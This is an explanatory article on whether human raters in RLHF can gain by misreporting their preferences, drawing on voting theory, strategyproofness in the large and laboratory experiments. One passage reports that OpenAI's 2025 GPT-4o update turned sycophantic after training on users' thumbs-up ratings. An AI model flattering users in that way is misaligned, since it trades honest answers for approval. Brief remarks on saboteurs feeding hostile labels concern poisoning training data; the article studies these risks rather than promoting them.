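# Does strategic manipulation of human feedback vanish with many raters?

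## How ratings train an AI model, and why a rater might misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. A developer shows people pairs of answers, asks which is better, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. The method is most useful for qualities that no automatic test can check, such as tone, tact or the right amount of detail. The people who judge the answers are raters, though many papers call them labelers or annotators.

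Ratings shape the model, so a rater who cares how it behaves may have a reason to misreport their opinion. Economists have long studied the same problem in elections and markets, and have often found that the gain from lying shrinks as the number of participants grows. Whether this also holds for AI training depends first on how training uses ratings to change the model's behaviour.

### From ratings to a trained model

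The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how much people would like that answer. Then they train the language model to write answers that get high numbers.

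In the collection step, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six options, from one answer being "much better" through "slightly better" to the other being "much better", plus a way to reject both. Some developers discard the strength before training. Lambert notes that an early and influential project at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a plain choice between the two answers.

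The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption about how people choose. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, a difference of 1 in its favour gives it 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons. A comparison adds almost nothing to that average if the reward model already puts the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and adds a lot if the model has the order wrong.

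OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them with its reward signals, and updates the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person has to read those responses. A few dozen choices by one rater can therefore affect replies to prompts that the rater never saw, which makes a rating worth manipulating.

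The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one reward, regardless of who is rating. Suppose 60 raters in 100 always choose blunt answers and 40 always choose polite ones. The fitted difference in reward is about 0.4, the same as if all 100 had a mild preference for blunt answers and chose them six times in ten. Training that pushes hard towards higher reward then makes the model give everybody blunt answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that pooling ratings this way largely sidesteps the problem of reconciling people who disagree, and they cite several studies in which minority groups' preferences lose influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says this kind of reward learning can act "like a hidden social welfare function", meaning an unannounced formula for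 trading one person's interests against another's, and can give people an incentive to report strategically.

### What counts as misreporting

A rater who mildly prefers blunt answers would, if honest, mark a blunt answer as "slightly better" than a polite one. But if they suspect that most colleagues like politeness and that a mild vote will barely change the average, they might mark every polite answer as terrible. Those ratings exaggerate a real preference, and they move the result further towards bluntness than honest ratings would.

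Raters can still exaggerate their preferences if the strength labels are thrown away. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a mild preference chooses inconsistently, so an honest rater with a slight taste for bluntness picks the blunt answer perhaps six times in ten. If the rater instead picks it every time, the fitting procedure estimates an enormous preference.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this into a definition. Each rater i has a personal reward function r_i. The rater's utility from a trained model π is the average of r_i over the prompts x that the model will face and the answers it will give:

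U_i(π) = E[ r_i(x, π(x)) ]

An honest rater labels according to their own reward function, r_i, while a strategic rater labels as if they held a different one, chosen so that the resulting model scores higher under r_i. The strategic rater cares about the reward estimates only because they affect how the finished model behaves.

Many ratings differ from one another, or are wrong, for reasons unrelated to strategy. The most common reason is honest disagreement. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts, and found wide differences in values within every country. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want the chatbot to affirm the user's faith, and others want a secular reply. A rater who strongly prefers one of these replies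 and rates it accordingly is doing the job properly.

Raters can also give unreliable ratings without trying to steer the model, because they are careless or have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions they have no view on, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. Raters may also read the instructions differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Using two datasets of human ratings, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so adding raters seems unlikely to average it out. Other raters cut corners. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI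 Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the work. All of these raters would presumably give the same answers if their ratings had no effect on the model.

A saboteur wants to make the model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish saboteurs from strategic raters by the methods that suit each. Researchers who study adversarial data assume that some fraction of the labels is hostile and try to limit the damage. Those who study strategic raters assume that people want a model they would like, and look for training rules under which honest ratings help them get it. Such rules will not make a saboteur honest, because a saboteur wants the model to fail.

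These types of rater can look identical in the data. If a rater chooses the blunt answer a hundred times out of a hundred, a developer can't tell from that record alone whether the rater sincerely and strongly prefers blunt answers, is exaggerating a weaker preference, or is clicking the shorter text to finish early.

### Strategyproof rules and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's reports into one result. Elections use them, and RLHF contains one whether or not its designers think of it that way. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is approximately strategyproof if the gain is never more than a stated small amount, ε. For a given set of reports by the others, the gain available to rater i is

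max over misreports of U_i(misreport, others) − U_i(truth, others)

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting and auction rules that developers train from data, calls this quantity regret. For every rater and every possible set of reports, regret is zero under a strategyproof rule and at most ε under an approximately strategyproof one. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same two definitions for RLHF, except that they average over the randomness in the labels, since even an honest rater doesn't choose the same way each time.

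Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem limiting which voting rules can be fully strategyproof, and *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026) restates it in modern terms. If at least three outcomes can each win under some set of ballots, a voting rule is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Any other rule has at least one profile (a full list of everyone's true preferences) at which some voter does better by lying.

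The theorem applies to rules that pick a winner without a lottery, when voters may hold any ranking of the outcomes. It requires at least three possible outcomes, because with only two, nobody gains by voting against their own favourite under a majority vote. A developer chooses among a vast range of possible model behaviours, so this requirement is easily met. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on the theorem to prove limits on what RLHF can achieve.

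Under the Borda count, a voting rule, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, derives a close link between this rule and direct preference optimization, a popular variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model. Suppose five raters rank four styles of answer: blunt, polite, chatty and evasive. Three put polite first and blunt second, two put blunt first and polite second, and all five put chatty third and evasive last. Polite wins by 13 points to 12. Now one of the two who prefer blunt answers moves polite to the bottom of the ballot, the same tactic as marking every polite answer as terrible. Polite drops to 11 points, and blunt wins.

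The theorem doesn't establish how often such an opportunity comes up or how much it is worth. With a hundred times as many raters as in the example, 300 favour politeness and 200 favour bluntness. Polite then leads by 1,300 points to 1,200, and the same lie takes 2 points off a lead of 100. The theorem implies that one person can still manipulate some profile of 500 raters, but under this rule that profile has to be close to a tie. The liar would also need a fairly good idea of how everyone else voted. A rule fails the theorem's test even if one person could exploit it in only one profile out of a billion. An and Du complain more generally that classical results of this kind are typically worst-case and ignore how preferences are distributed in real data.

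Some theorists have responded by weakening the requirement, but this doesn't always help. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* proposes a milder condition and proves that it is equivalent to the original for rules that use only voters' first choices, so the impossibility still applies to those rules. Others have tried to measure the average gain from misreporting and how it changes with the number of voters.

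### One voice among many

The simplest hopeful argument about RLHF is that one rater among n has little influence. Suppose the developer averages scores on a scale from −3 to 3, and a rater whose honest score is 1 reports 3. This moves the average by 2/n. With five raters the change is 0.4, which could easily change the result. With 3,603 raters it is less than 0.001. Economists have a more careful version called strategyproofness in the large, in which the expected gain from misreporting goes to zero as the number of participants grows.

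The argument assumes that raters act separately, that they have similar weight, and that many of them rate each subject. If 500 of those 3,603 raters agree to exaggerate together, the average moves 500 times as far as it would with one, by almost 0.3. A person who supplies a fifth of the labels has roughly as much influence as one of five equal raters, however many raters there are. If only four people rate medical questions in Polish, the thousands who rate other things may do little to limit each one's influence on those questions.

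The numbers of raters in recent open datasets look reassuring at first. Wang and colleagues report the figures for HelpSteer3-Preference, and Zhang and colleagues report those for their own Community Alignment dataset and two older ones, PRISM and Anthropic's HH.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 40,476 | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
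| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1 |
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1 |

Manipulation looks like a much bigger problem in the last column than in the first. The last column probably overstates it, because a reward model generalises, and other people's ratings of similar prompts dilute any single rating. The n that matters for a given behaviour lies somewhere between the two columns and can't be read off a table. Pool size is also irrelevant under some rules. Wang and colleagues dropped a comparison from HelpSteer3-Preference if even one rater marked neither response as valid, so any rater could remove any item assigned to them.

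Much less is public about the rater pools behind commercial models, and Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. The available figures are large. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese press feature. That number covers every kind of training data, not only ratings. OpenAI employs "thousands and thousands of contractors", according to a 404 Media report quoted by Schwartz.

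Ordinary users also supply ratings, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons or by picking between two replies. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The company thinks the new signal probably contributed, since users can favour agreeable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chat assistant on the heart emojis that people attach to its messages. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a system for improving chatbots already in use, reports that such signals proved unreliable because users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is saying thank you and good night. The system now uses predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers. Lambert notes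 that some applications train on users' choices while others use them only to compare models, so a user who presses the button may not know whether it will affect training.

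## What large-market theorems prove when everyone shares one model

Most theorems about large numbers of participants concern markets, where each participant receives something of their own, such as a bond or a school place, whereas raters all receive the same model. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, give a definition and a theorem general enough to cover both cases. When everyone shares one model, a training rule meets the definition almost automatically, so the definition gives a developer little help in choosing a rule. The size of the gain from misreporting at a given number of raters is more useful, and it differs a good deal between rules.

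### The definition

Suppose n people each submit a report, and a rule turns the reports into outcomes. Write t for one person's true preferences and t′ for a misreport. The person doesn't know what the others will report, but treats each of their reports as an independent draw from some distribution D. The expected gain from misreporting is

G_n(t, t′, D) = E[u_t | report t′] − E[u_t | report t]

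where u_t is the person's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rule is strategyproof in the large if, for every ε > 0 and every D that gives each possible report some chance of appearing, there is a number n₀ such that G_n ≤ ε for all n ≥ n₀ and for all t and t′.

This is weaker than strategyproofness in two ways. Honesty has to be only approximately best, and only once n is large enough. It also has to be best only on average over what the others might report, rather than for every possible set of reports.

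A vote among three styles of answer, won by the style with the most first choices, shows why the averaging matters. One rater likes blunt answers best, then polite ones, then chatty ones. If the other 10,000 raters split evenly between polite and chatty, this rater gains by voting for polite instead of blunt. Ten million raters could split the same way, and approximate strategyproofness has to hold for every possible set of reports, so the rule never becomes approximately strategyproof, however many people vote. It can still be strategyproof in the large, because exact ties become rarer as the number of raters grows.

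A looser standard, approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be nearly optimal against one distribution of reports, which everyone is assumed to know. Azevedo and Budish's definition falls between this standard and the stricter one. It requires honesty to be close to optimal for participants who have a rough, possibly mistaken idea of what others want but don't know exactly what others will report.

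The economic idea behind this is price-taking. A shopper who buys one loaf treats the price of bread as fixed, and a participant in a large market can treat the overall pattern of reports as fixed too. The Wharton business school used this argument in 2013 to persuade students to be honest with its new course allocation system. It told them in training slides that they couldn't influence the prices because "you are only one of 1600 students".

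### Why size reduces the gain

Azevedo and Budish's main theorem splits the gain from misreporting into two parts. Let R be the final tally of everyone's reports, including the person's own. Let u(t′, R) be the person's true utility from the outcome that goes to somebody who reported t′ when the tally is R. Then the gain equals

Σ P(R | t) · [u(t′, R) − u(t, R)]  +  Σ [P(R | t′) − P(R | t)] · u(t′, R)

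where both sums run over all possible tallies. The left-hand sum is envy: how much the person would prefer the outcome that goes to people who report t′, if the tally stayed the same. The right-hand sum is influence: how much the person gains because their own report makes some tallies likelier and others less likely.

A rule is envy-free if nobody ever prefers another person's outcome to their own. Under such a rule the envy part is zero or negative, so only influence can make a misreport pay. Azevedo and Budish (2018), in the *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"*, bound the influence part by comparing how likely each tally is under the two reports:

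P(R | t′) / P(R | t) = (share of t′ in R ÷ expected share of t′) / (share of t in R ÷ expected share of t)

Suppose 10,000 raters choose between blunt and polite, and every rater except ours is equally likely to pick either. The number of blunt votes will usually be within about 50 of 5,000. By the formula, a tally of 5,050 blunt votes is about 2% more likely if our rater votes blunt than if they vote polite. One vote changes the probability of tallies much further from 5,000 by a larger percentage, but those tallies hardly ever occur. As the number of raters n grows, random variation in the shares shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the influence of one report.

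Under an envy-free rule, the theorem bounds the gain by C · n^(−1/2+δ) for any small δ > 0, where the constant C depends on D and δ. The bound is weaker, C · n^(−1/4+δ), for rules that are envy-free only after a lottery breaks ties, meaning that nobody envies a person with a worse lottery number.

### Markets in which size doesn't help

Some rules fail the test because a misreport improves the liar's own outcome, even if it affects no one else. In a pay-as-bid auction of government bonds, each winner pays the price they offered. A bidder who values a bond at 100 and expects offers above 95 to win should offer a little over 95, even if there are a million bidders. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same market-clearing price, so a bidder too small to move that price has no reason to offer less than the bond is worth to them.

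Boston's former method of assigning school places has the same weakness as the pay-as-bid auction. In a simplified version that Azevedo and Budish analyse, each student names one school, a lottery decides who gets in if too many name it, and the losers get no place at any school. Suppose a popular school has room for a quarter of the students who name it, and a less popular one has room for everyone who names it. A student who values the popular school at 1 and the other at 0.6 can expect 0.25 from honestly naming the popular school and 0.6 from naming the other. Multiplying the numbers of students and places by ten changes neither figure.

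Many cities use deferred acceptance instead. Students apply to their favourite school, schools provisionally hold the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice. Nobody loses a place at their second choice by trying for their first. This method is strategyproof for the students. When the other side also reports preferences, as hospitals do when hiring doctors, it is strategyproof in the large for that side.

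Azevedo and Budish sorted about a dozen rules in this way and compared the result with field studies. They found evidence of strategic misreporting for every rule that failed their test. Bidders shaded their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions but hardly at all in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. Some Boston parents ranked a relatively unpopular school high to be sure of a place. Others wasted their top choices on schools they couldn't get into, and in extreme cases their children got none of the schools on their list. Harvard Business School students misreported which courses they wanted, often badly, and ended up worse off on average than if everyone had been honest.

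The pattern fits the theory, but the rules also differ in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Surveys of American medical graduates applying for hospital posts have found that people sometimes misreport even under strategyproof rules. Azevedo and Budish call the record for rules that pass their test positive but incomplete.

The paper also shows how to repair many of the rules that fail. A central system collects everyone's preferences, works out each person's best strategy given the preferences it has received, and plays it on their behalf. In a large market, nobody gains by lying to such a system, as long as the best strategies don't change abruptly when the mix of preferences changes slightly. The Boston method meets this condition. The paper cautions that participants may find the system hard to understand.

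### A shared model passes almost automatically

RLHF gives everyone the same outcome, unlike any of the rules in that comparison, so extending the theorem to a shared model requires a short inference. For any given tally, all raters get the same model whatever they reported, so u(t′, R) = u(t, R) and the envy part is exactly zero. Only influence remains, and it shrinks under any anonymous rule, meaning one that ignores who submitted which report. Under the theorem's assumptions, every anonymous rule for training a shared model is therefore strategyproof in the large.

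This includes some terrible rules. Suppose a developer asks raters to vote for blunt or polite answers, then trains the model to use whichever style gets fewer votes. A rater who prefers blunt answers should always vote for polite ones, however many raters there are. But doing so helps only if that one vote changes the result, and the chance of that goes to zero as the number of raters grows, so the rule passes.

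A stranger rule would produce a blunt model if the number of blunt votes is even and a polite one if it is odd. Every vote changes the result, but the rule still passes because, with many independent voters, nobody can predict which way their vote will change it.

In markets, the test separates rules that encourage misreporting from rules that don't. When all raters share one model, every training rule passes, so passing is no evidence that a rule is well designed. The inference also assumes that raters receive nothing except the shared model. A bonus for agreeing with colleagues, or a model that adapts to each user, would give raters private outcomes. Either could reintroduce envy, and a rater might then still benefit from misreporting however large the pool became.

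RLHF also strains several of the theorem's other assumptions:

- **A fixed, finite set of reports and outcomes.** A rater who makes 50 two-way choices can submit any of 2^50 reports, which is about 10^15. Most of these will never appear in a pool of a few thousand people, so one unusual report is always visible in the tally. A rule that reacted to such a report could give one person a lot of influence. Averages don't react in this way, but the theorem's general bound offers little reassurance at these numbers.
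- **Anonymity.** A developer who gives more weight to raters with a good track record breaks this assumption. Azevedo and Budish extend their definition to rules that treat a fixed number of groups differently.
- **Independent reports.** The theorem excludes raters who coordinate. It also excludes raters who are uncertain about some common influence on everyone's answers, such as how the pool will read a new set of instructions.
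- **Full support.** Every possible report must have some chance of appearing, though this chance can be tiny.
- **Private values.** Raters care about the model only according to their own preferences, and wouldn't change their minds on learning what others think. This suits questions of tone better than questions of fact.

### How much one rater can change

Every anonymous rule passes, so it is more informative to compare rules by how much one rater can change the result at a given n. With an average, a rater can reliably shift the result, but by at most 1/n of the scale's width, or 0.0006 for 10,000 raters scoring from −3 to 3.

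In a majority vote between two options, one rater usually changes nothing and occasionally changes everything. The rater is pivotal when the others are tied. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the number of votes for one option follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √n/2. The chance of an exact tie is the height of that curve at its peak, or approximately

√(2 / (πn))

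Carroll (2013), in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, gives precise upper and lower bounds on this figure. At n = 10,000 it is 0.8%. As a share of what is at stake, that is 80 times the 0.01% by which one rater can move an average.

The chance of being pivotal falls sharply if opinion leans one way. If each of the other raters votes for one option with probability p, the figure above is multiplied by (4p(1−p))^(n/2). With 10,000 raters and a 52 to 48 split, that factor is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance drops to roughly 3 in a million.

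That calculation assumes the rater knows the lean exactly. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, object that independent draws from one known distribution leave almost no uncertainty in a large electorate. A real voter may think a candidate could get anything from 45% to 55% of the vote, and no single distribution of independent votes can represent that belief. If every share in that range is equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 10/n for large n. That chance falls faster than in the evenly split case, but far more slowly than with a known lean.

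| Raters | Others evenly split | Known 52–48 lean | Anywhere from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.0003% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | effectively zero | 0.01% |

A rater who is unsure what the other raters think probably has beliefs closer to the last column than to the one before it. The choice of column hardly matters with a hundred raters, but with 10,000 it changes the answer by a factor of several hundred.

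In a two-way majority vote, honesty is already optimal, so these figures are only upper bounds on the gain from misreporting. Misreporting can benefit a rater when there are three or more options, or when raters can exaggerate. Averaging allows exaggeration, but the effect of everyone exaggerating is a separate question. The difference between averaging and voting can also disappear during training. If the developer pushes the model hard towards whichever style has the higher average, a change of 0.0006 can decide the model's style when the averages are nearly tied.

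### Comparing voting rules

Carroll measures the incentive to manipulate a voting rule by the rule's susceptibility, which is the largest expected gain any voter could get from a misreport. The maximum covers all preferences, all misreports and all beliefs in which the others vote independently according to the same distribution. Utilities run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

For plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, susceptibility with three options equals the chance of casting the deciding vote in an evenly split electorate, about √(2/(πn)). The worst case is a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning and who expects the other two options to tie.

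The Borda count is more susceptible to manipulation when there are many options. In Carroll's example, a voter expects everyone else to put the same two options on top and to split evenly over which comes first. The voter moves their favourite's rival from second place to last, as the rater in the earlier example did with polite answers. With k options, this takes k − 2 points from the rival and none from the favourite, so as k grows, the lie can change the result in a wider range of close votes.

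Under the single transferable vote, voters rank the options. Each round eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to each voter's next remaining choice. A voter may be able to decide which of two minor options is eliminated first, which can determine the winner. Minor options have few votes, so ties between them are comparatively likely. The minimax rule picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest.

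| Rule | Worst expected gain, k options, large n | k = 5, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | between ½√(k/(πn)) and √(k/(πn)) | 0.6% to 1.3% |
| Borda | at least √(2/(πn)) × (k − 2)/2, with the fraction rounded up | at least 1.6% |
| Single transferable vote | at least √(2^(k−1)/(πn)) | at least 2.3% |
| Minimax | at least about 0.0002 × n^(−1/4) | at least 0.002% |

The percentages are approximate because they apply large-n formulas to a finite n. Plurality does well by this measure. Carroll (2012) notes in the doctoral thesis *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents* that several voting systems with a reputation for resisting manipulation are more susceptible than plurality.

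The gain from manipulation under minimax falls only as n^(−1/4), more slowly than n^(−1/2), but the slower rate doesn't by itself show that minimax is a worse choice for any real pool of raters. The constant in Carroll's lower bound is so small that, with four options, the bound exceeds plurality's upper bound only beyond about 600 trillion voters. The real gain under minimax may well be larger than this lower bound.

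These are also worst cases over what a rater might believe about the others, and a typical rater may have much less to gain. In the earlier example of 500 raters ranking four styles under the Borda count, a rater who expects the others to split evenly between blunt and polite gains up to 3.6% of what is at stake by putting polite last. A rater who knows that opinion leans 60 to 40 gains at most about one millionth of what is at stake.

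Halpern and colleagues study voters who think that others tend to agree with them, meaning that, other things being equal, each voter expects their own favourite to do better than any rival. They prove that honesty is then exactly optimal under plurality, with any number of voters. Among rules that give points for each position on the ballot, only plurality has this property across the beliefs they study. With three options, the Borda count lacks this property for any number of voters. The result applies to raters who assume that their tastes are widely shared, but not to raters who know that they are in a minority, who may have the strongest reason to misreport.

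### Why the gain rarely reaches zero

A large pool of raters makes the expected gain from manipulation small, but with three or more options it almost never eliminates that gain. *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences* (McLennan, 2007) considers anonymous voting rules, including ones that use lotteries, that never choose an option if everyone prefers some other one. With at least three options, only one of these rules leaves no gain for voters who believe that the others vote independently: draw a voter at random and choose that voter's favourite.

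The proof starts, roughly, from a misreport that changes the chance that the winner comes from a group of options the voter ranks above all the rest. McLennan picks one tally of the others' votes at which this happens, then constructs a distribution of independent votes under which that tally is far more likely than any other at which the misreport matters. A voter who believes votes follow that distribution, and who has the right utilities, gains by lying. The construction works for any number of voters n, because the belief can be chosen to fit n.

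For RLHF, the surviving rule would choose one rater at random and train the model entirely to that person's taste. It is perfectly strategyproof, but few developers would want it. Relaxing the efficiency requirement slightly doesn't help much. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2015) proves that if a rule may choose, with a small probability ε, an option that everyone likes less than some other option, it must still be within a distance proportional to ε of the random draw.

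Allowing voters a small gain from manipulation helps more. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) summarises how small that gain can be. Eleanor Birrell and Rafael Pass found good rules whose gain is of order 1/n with n voters, but showed that an impossibility result returns if the gain must shrink faster than 1/n². Carroll proved a version of McLennan's result for rules without lotteries, in which the impossibility returns if the gain must shrink faster than n^(−3/2). With 10,000 raters, and ignoring constants, these gains are about one in ten thousand for 1/n, one in a hundred million for 1/n² and one in a million for n^(−3/2).

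### How large is large?

Azevedo and Budish give no threshold for how many participants make a market large. They write that there is rarely a "simple bright-line answer", and that even theorems about one specific rule seldom settle whether 1,000 participants is a large number, because convergence is often slow or the bound contains a large constant. Double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices, are a rare exception. In one simple case, six buyers and six sellers are enough to bring the market within 1% of full efficiency. Azevedo and Budish suggest using data or simulations to check whether a particular market is large enough.

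Part of the difficulty is that the definition lets n₀ depend on the distribution of the others' reports. Under the odd-or-even rule, if 40% of the others vote for blunt answers, the expected gain from a misreport is negligible with a hundred raters. If only one in 10,000 does, a rater in a pool of 10,000 can still gain about 13% of what is at stake, because the others will often cast no blunt votes at all. The rule passes the test in both cases, but it needs a far larger pool in the second.

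In a majority vote with evenly split opinion, a rater's chance of casting the deciding vote falls below 1% at about 6,400 raters and below 0.1% at about 640,000. The HelpSteer3-Preference pool would be just large enough to reach the 1% mark if everyone in it voted on the same question, but at most five raters judged each comparison. With five raters and evenly split opinion, each has a 37.5% chance of casting the deciding vote.

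## Why raters may misreport even when the gain is tiny

One rater among 10,000 can barely move an average, so each rater can gain little by trying to shift it. But if exaggeration carries no penalty, the best report is still the most extreme one available, and thousands of such reports can noticeably change the model. Raters may also have reasons to misreport that don't shrink as the pool grows, such as concern for the model's other users or pay that depends on agreeing with colleagues.

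### Small gains and large lies

Suppose raters say how blunt a model should be, from 0 (as polite as possible) to 1 (as blunt as possible), and the developer trains the model to match the average. Each rater has an ideal point on this scale and wants the result to be as close to it as possible. One rater's ideal is 0.5, and the other 9,999 reports average 0.4. If this rater honestly reports 0.5, the result is 0.40001. If the rater reports 1, it is 0.40006. Exaggerating by half the scale moves the result only 0.00005 closer to the rater's ideal, but no other report moves it closer.

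Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, derive the best report for any rater. It depends on what the result would be if the rater reported 0, which is the sum of everyone else's reports divided by n. If that result is above the rater's ideal, 0 is the best report. If it is below the ideal by more than 1/n, even a report of 1 won't reach the ideal, so 1 is best. An intermediate report is best only if the shortfall is between 0 and 1/n, because the rater can then hit the ideal exactly. Hardly any raters in a large pool are in that position.

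A large pool can make lies bigger, because raters with very little weight don't worry about pushing the average past the result they want. That worry may hold back a rater with a lot of weight. *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) shows that this also holds when voters don't know each other's tastes.

In equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own report, almost everyone whose ideal is above the result x reports 1, and almost everyone whose ideal is below it reports 0. The average of these reports is simply the share of raters who report 1. If F(t) is the share of raters whose ideal is at most t, then for large n

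x = 1 − F(x)

In a pool that leans towards politeness, with F(t) = √t, half the raters have an ideal of 0.25 or less, and only a tenth have one above 0.81. Honest reports would average 1/3. In equilibrium, the average report x solves x = 1 − √x, so x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. About 62% of raters report 0 and 38% report 1.

The raters could get there by reacting to each other. If everyone reports honestly at first, the result is 0.333. Raters with ideals above 0.333 then switch to 1 and the rest switch to 0, which raises the result to 0.423. Raters with ideals between 0.333 and 0.423 now find the model too blunt and switch to 0, so the result falls to 0.350. The swings shrink until the result settles at 0.382. This is above the honest average because raters who want a polite model have little room to exaggerate. Someone whose ideal is 0.1 can lower their report by only 0.1, while someone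 whose ideal is 0.5 can raise theirs by 0.5.

The number of raters doesn't appear in the equation, so the combined effect of everyone's lies is about 0.05 with either 100 or 10,000 raters, even though each person's lie matters a hundred times less in the larger pool. Averaging is still strategyproof in the large, but a small gain can be reason enough to lie when people lose nothing by it.

The distortion can be larger than in this example. Renault and Trannoy prove that if honest reports would average a, the equilibrium lies between 1 − √(1 − a) and √a. For an honest average of 0.5, that range runs from 0.29 to 0.71. The equilibrium reaches the top of the range when 71% of raters want 0.71 and the rest want 0. Honest reports would average about 0.5, but if the larger group all report 1, the average rises to the 0.71 they want. When raters' ideals are spread evenly over the scale, the exaggerations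 cancel out, and the honest average and the equilibrium are both 0.5. The developer still loses information, since a rater who wants 0.6 and a rater who wants 1 submit the same report.

France's training tax works in a similar way. Firms must pay it, but they choose which schools and programmes receive the money, so the overall split is a weighted average of their choices. Renault and Trannoy point out that firms, especially small ones, typically give their whole payment to one institution. This fits the theory, though a small firm might do the same just to save paperwork.

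### Do people exaggerate in practice?

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested averaging in the laboratory because existing theories disagreed about how much people would distort their votes. According to Renault and Trannoy, the participants didn't strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the outcome fell between what honest and fully strategic voting would have produced.

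Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite the same experiment as support for the theory of extreme voting, but their own results support the theory more clearly. They had groups of five students in Karlsruhe divide a budget among three projects by averaging their proposals. Each student was assigned an ideal split and earned more the closer the outcome came to it. Excluding cases where honesty was the equilibrium strategy, only 5.7% of votes were honest. When students knew nothing about each other's ideal splits, 21% of votes were honest in the first round and 2% in the fifth, so they seem to have learned to exaggerate. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, also studied groups of five and found that people kept exaggerating even when the rule discarded the highest and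 lowest reports.

These students each controlled a fifth of the result and saw the outcome after every round. A rater in a pool of thousands has far less influence and may never find out what difference their rating made, so learning to exaggerate should be harder.

People seem to be more honest outside the laboratory. For *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022), Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to divide €100 per group between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups took the average of their votes and half took the median, which gives voters much less reason to exaggerate. About five people per group voted, so each vote carried roughly as much weight as in the laboratory. Votes were no more extreme under the average than under the median, and only 5 of the 74 people who voted under the average said they had voted untruthfully.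 With so few voters, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two rules. Most students may have voted honestly because their pay didn't depend on the result.

Many people also dislike lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines 90 experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, in which people could earn money by misreporting something only they knew. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and is paid more for reporting a higher number. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this share changed little when the payments were 500 times larger.

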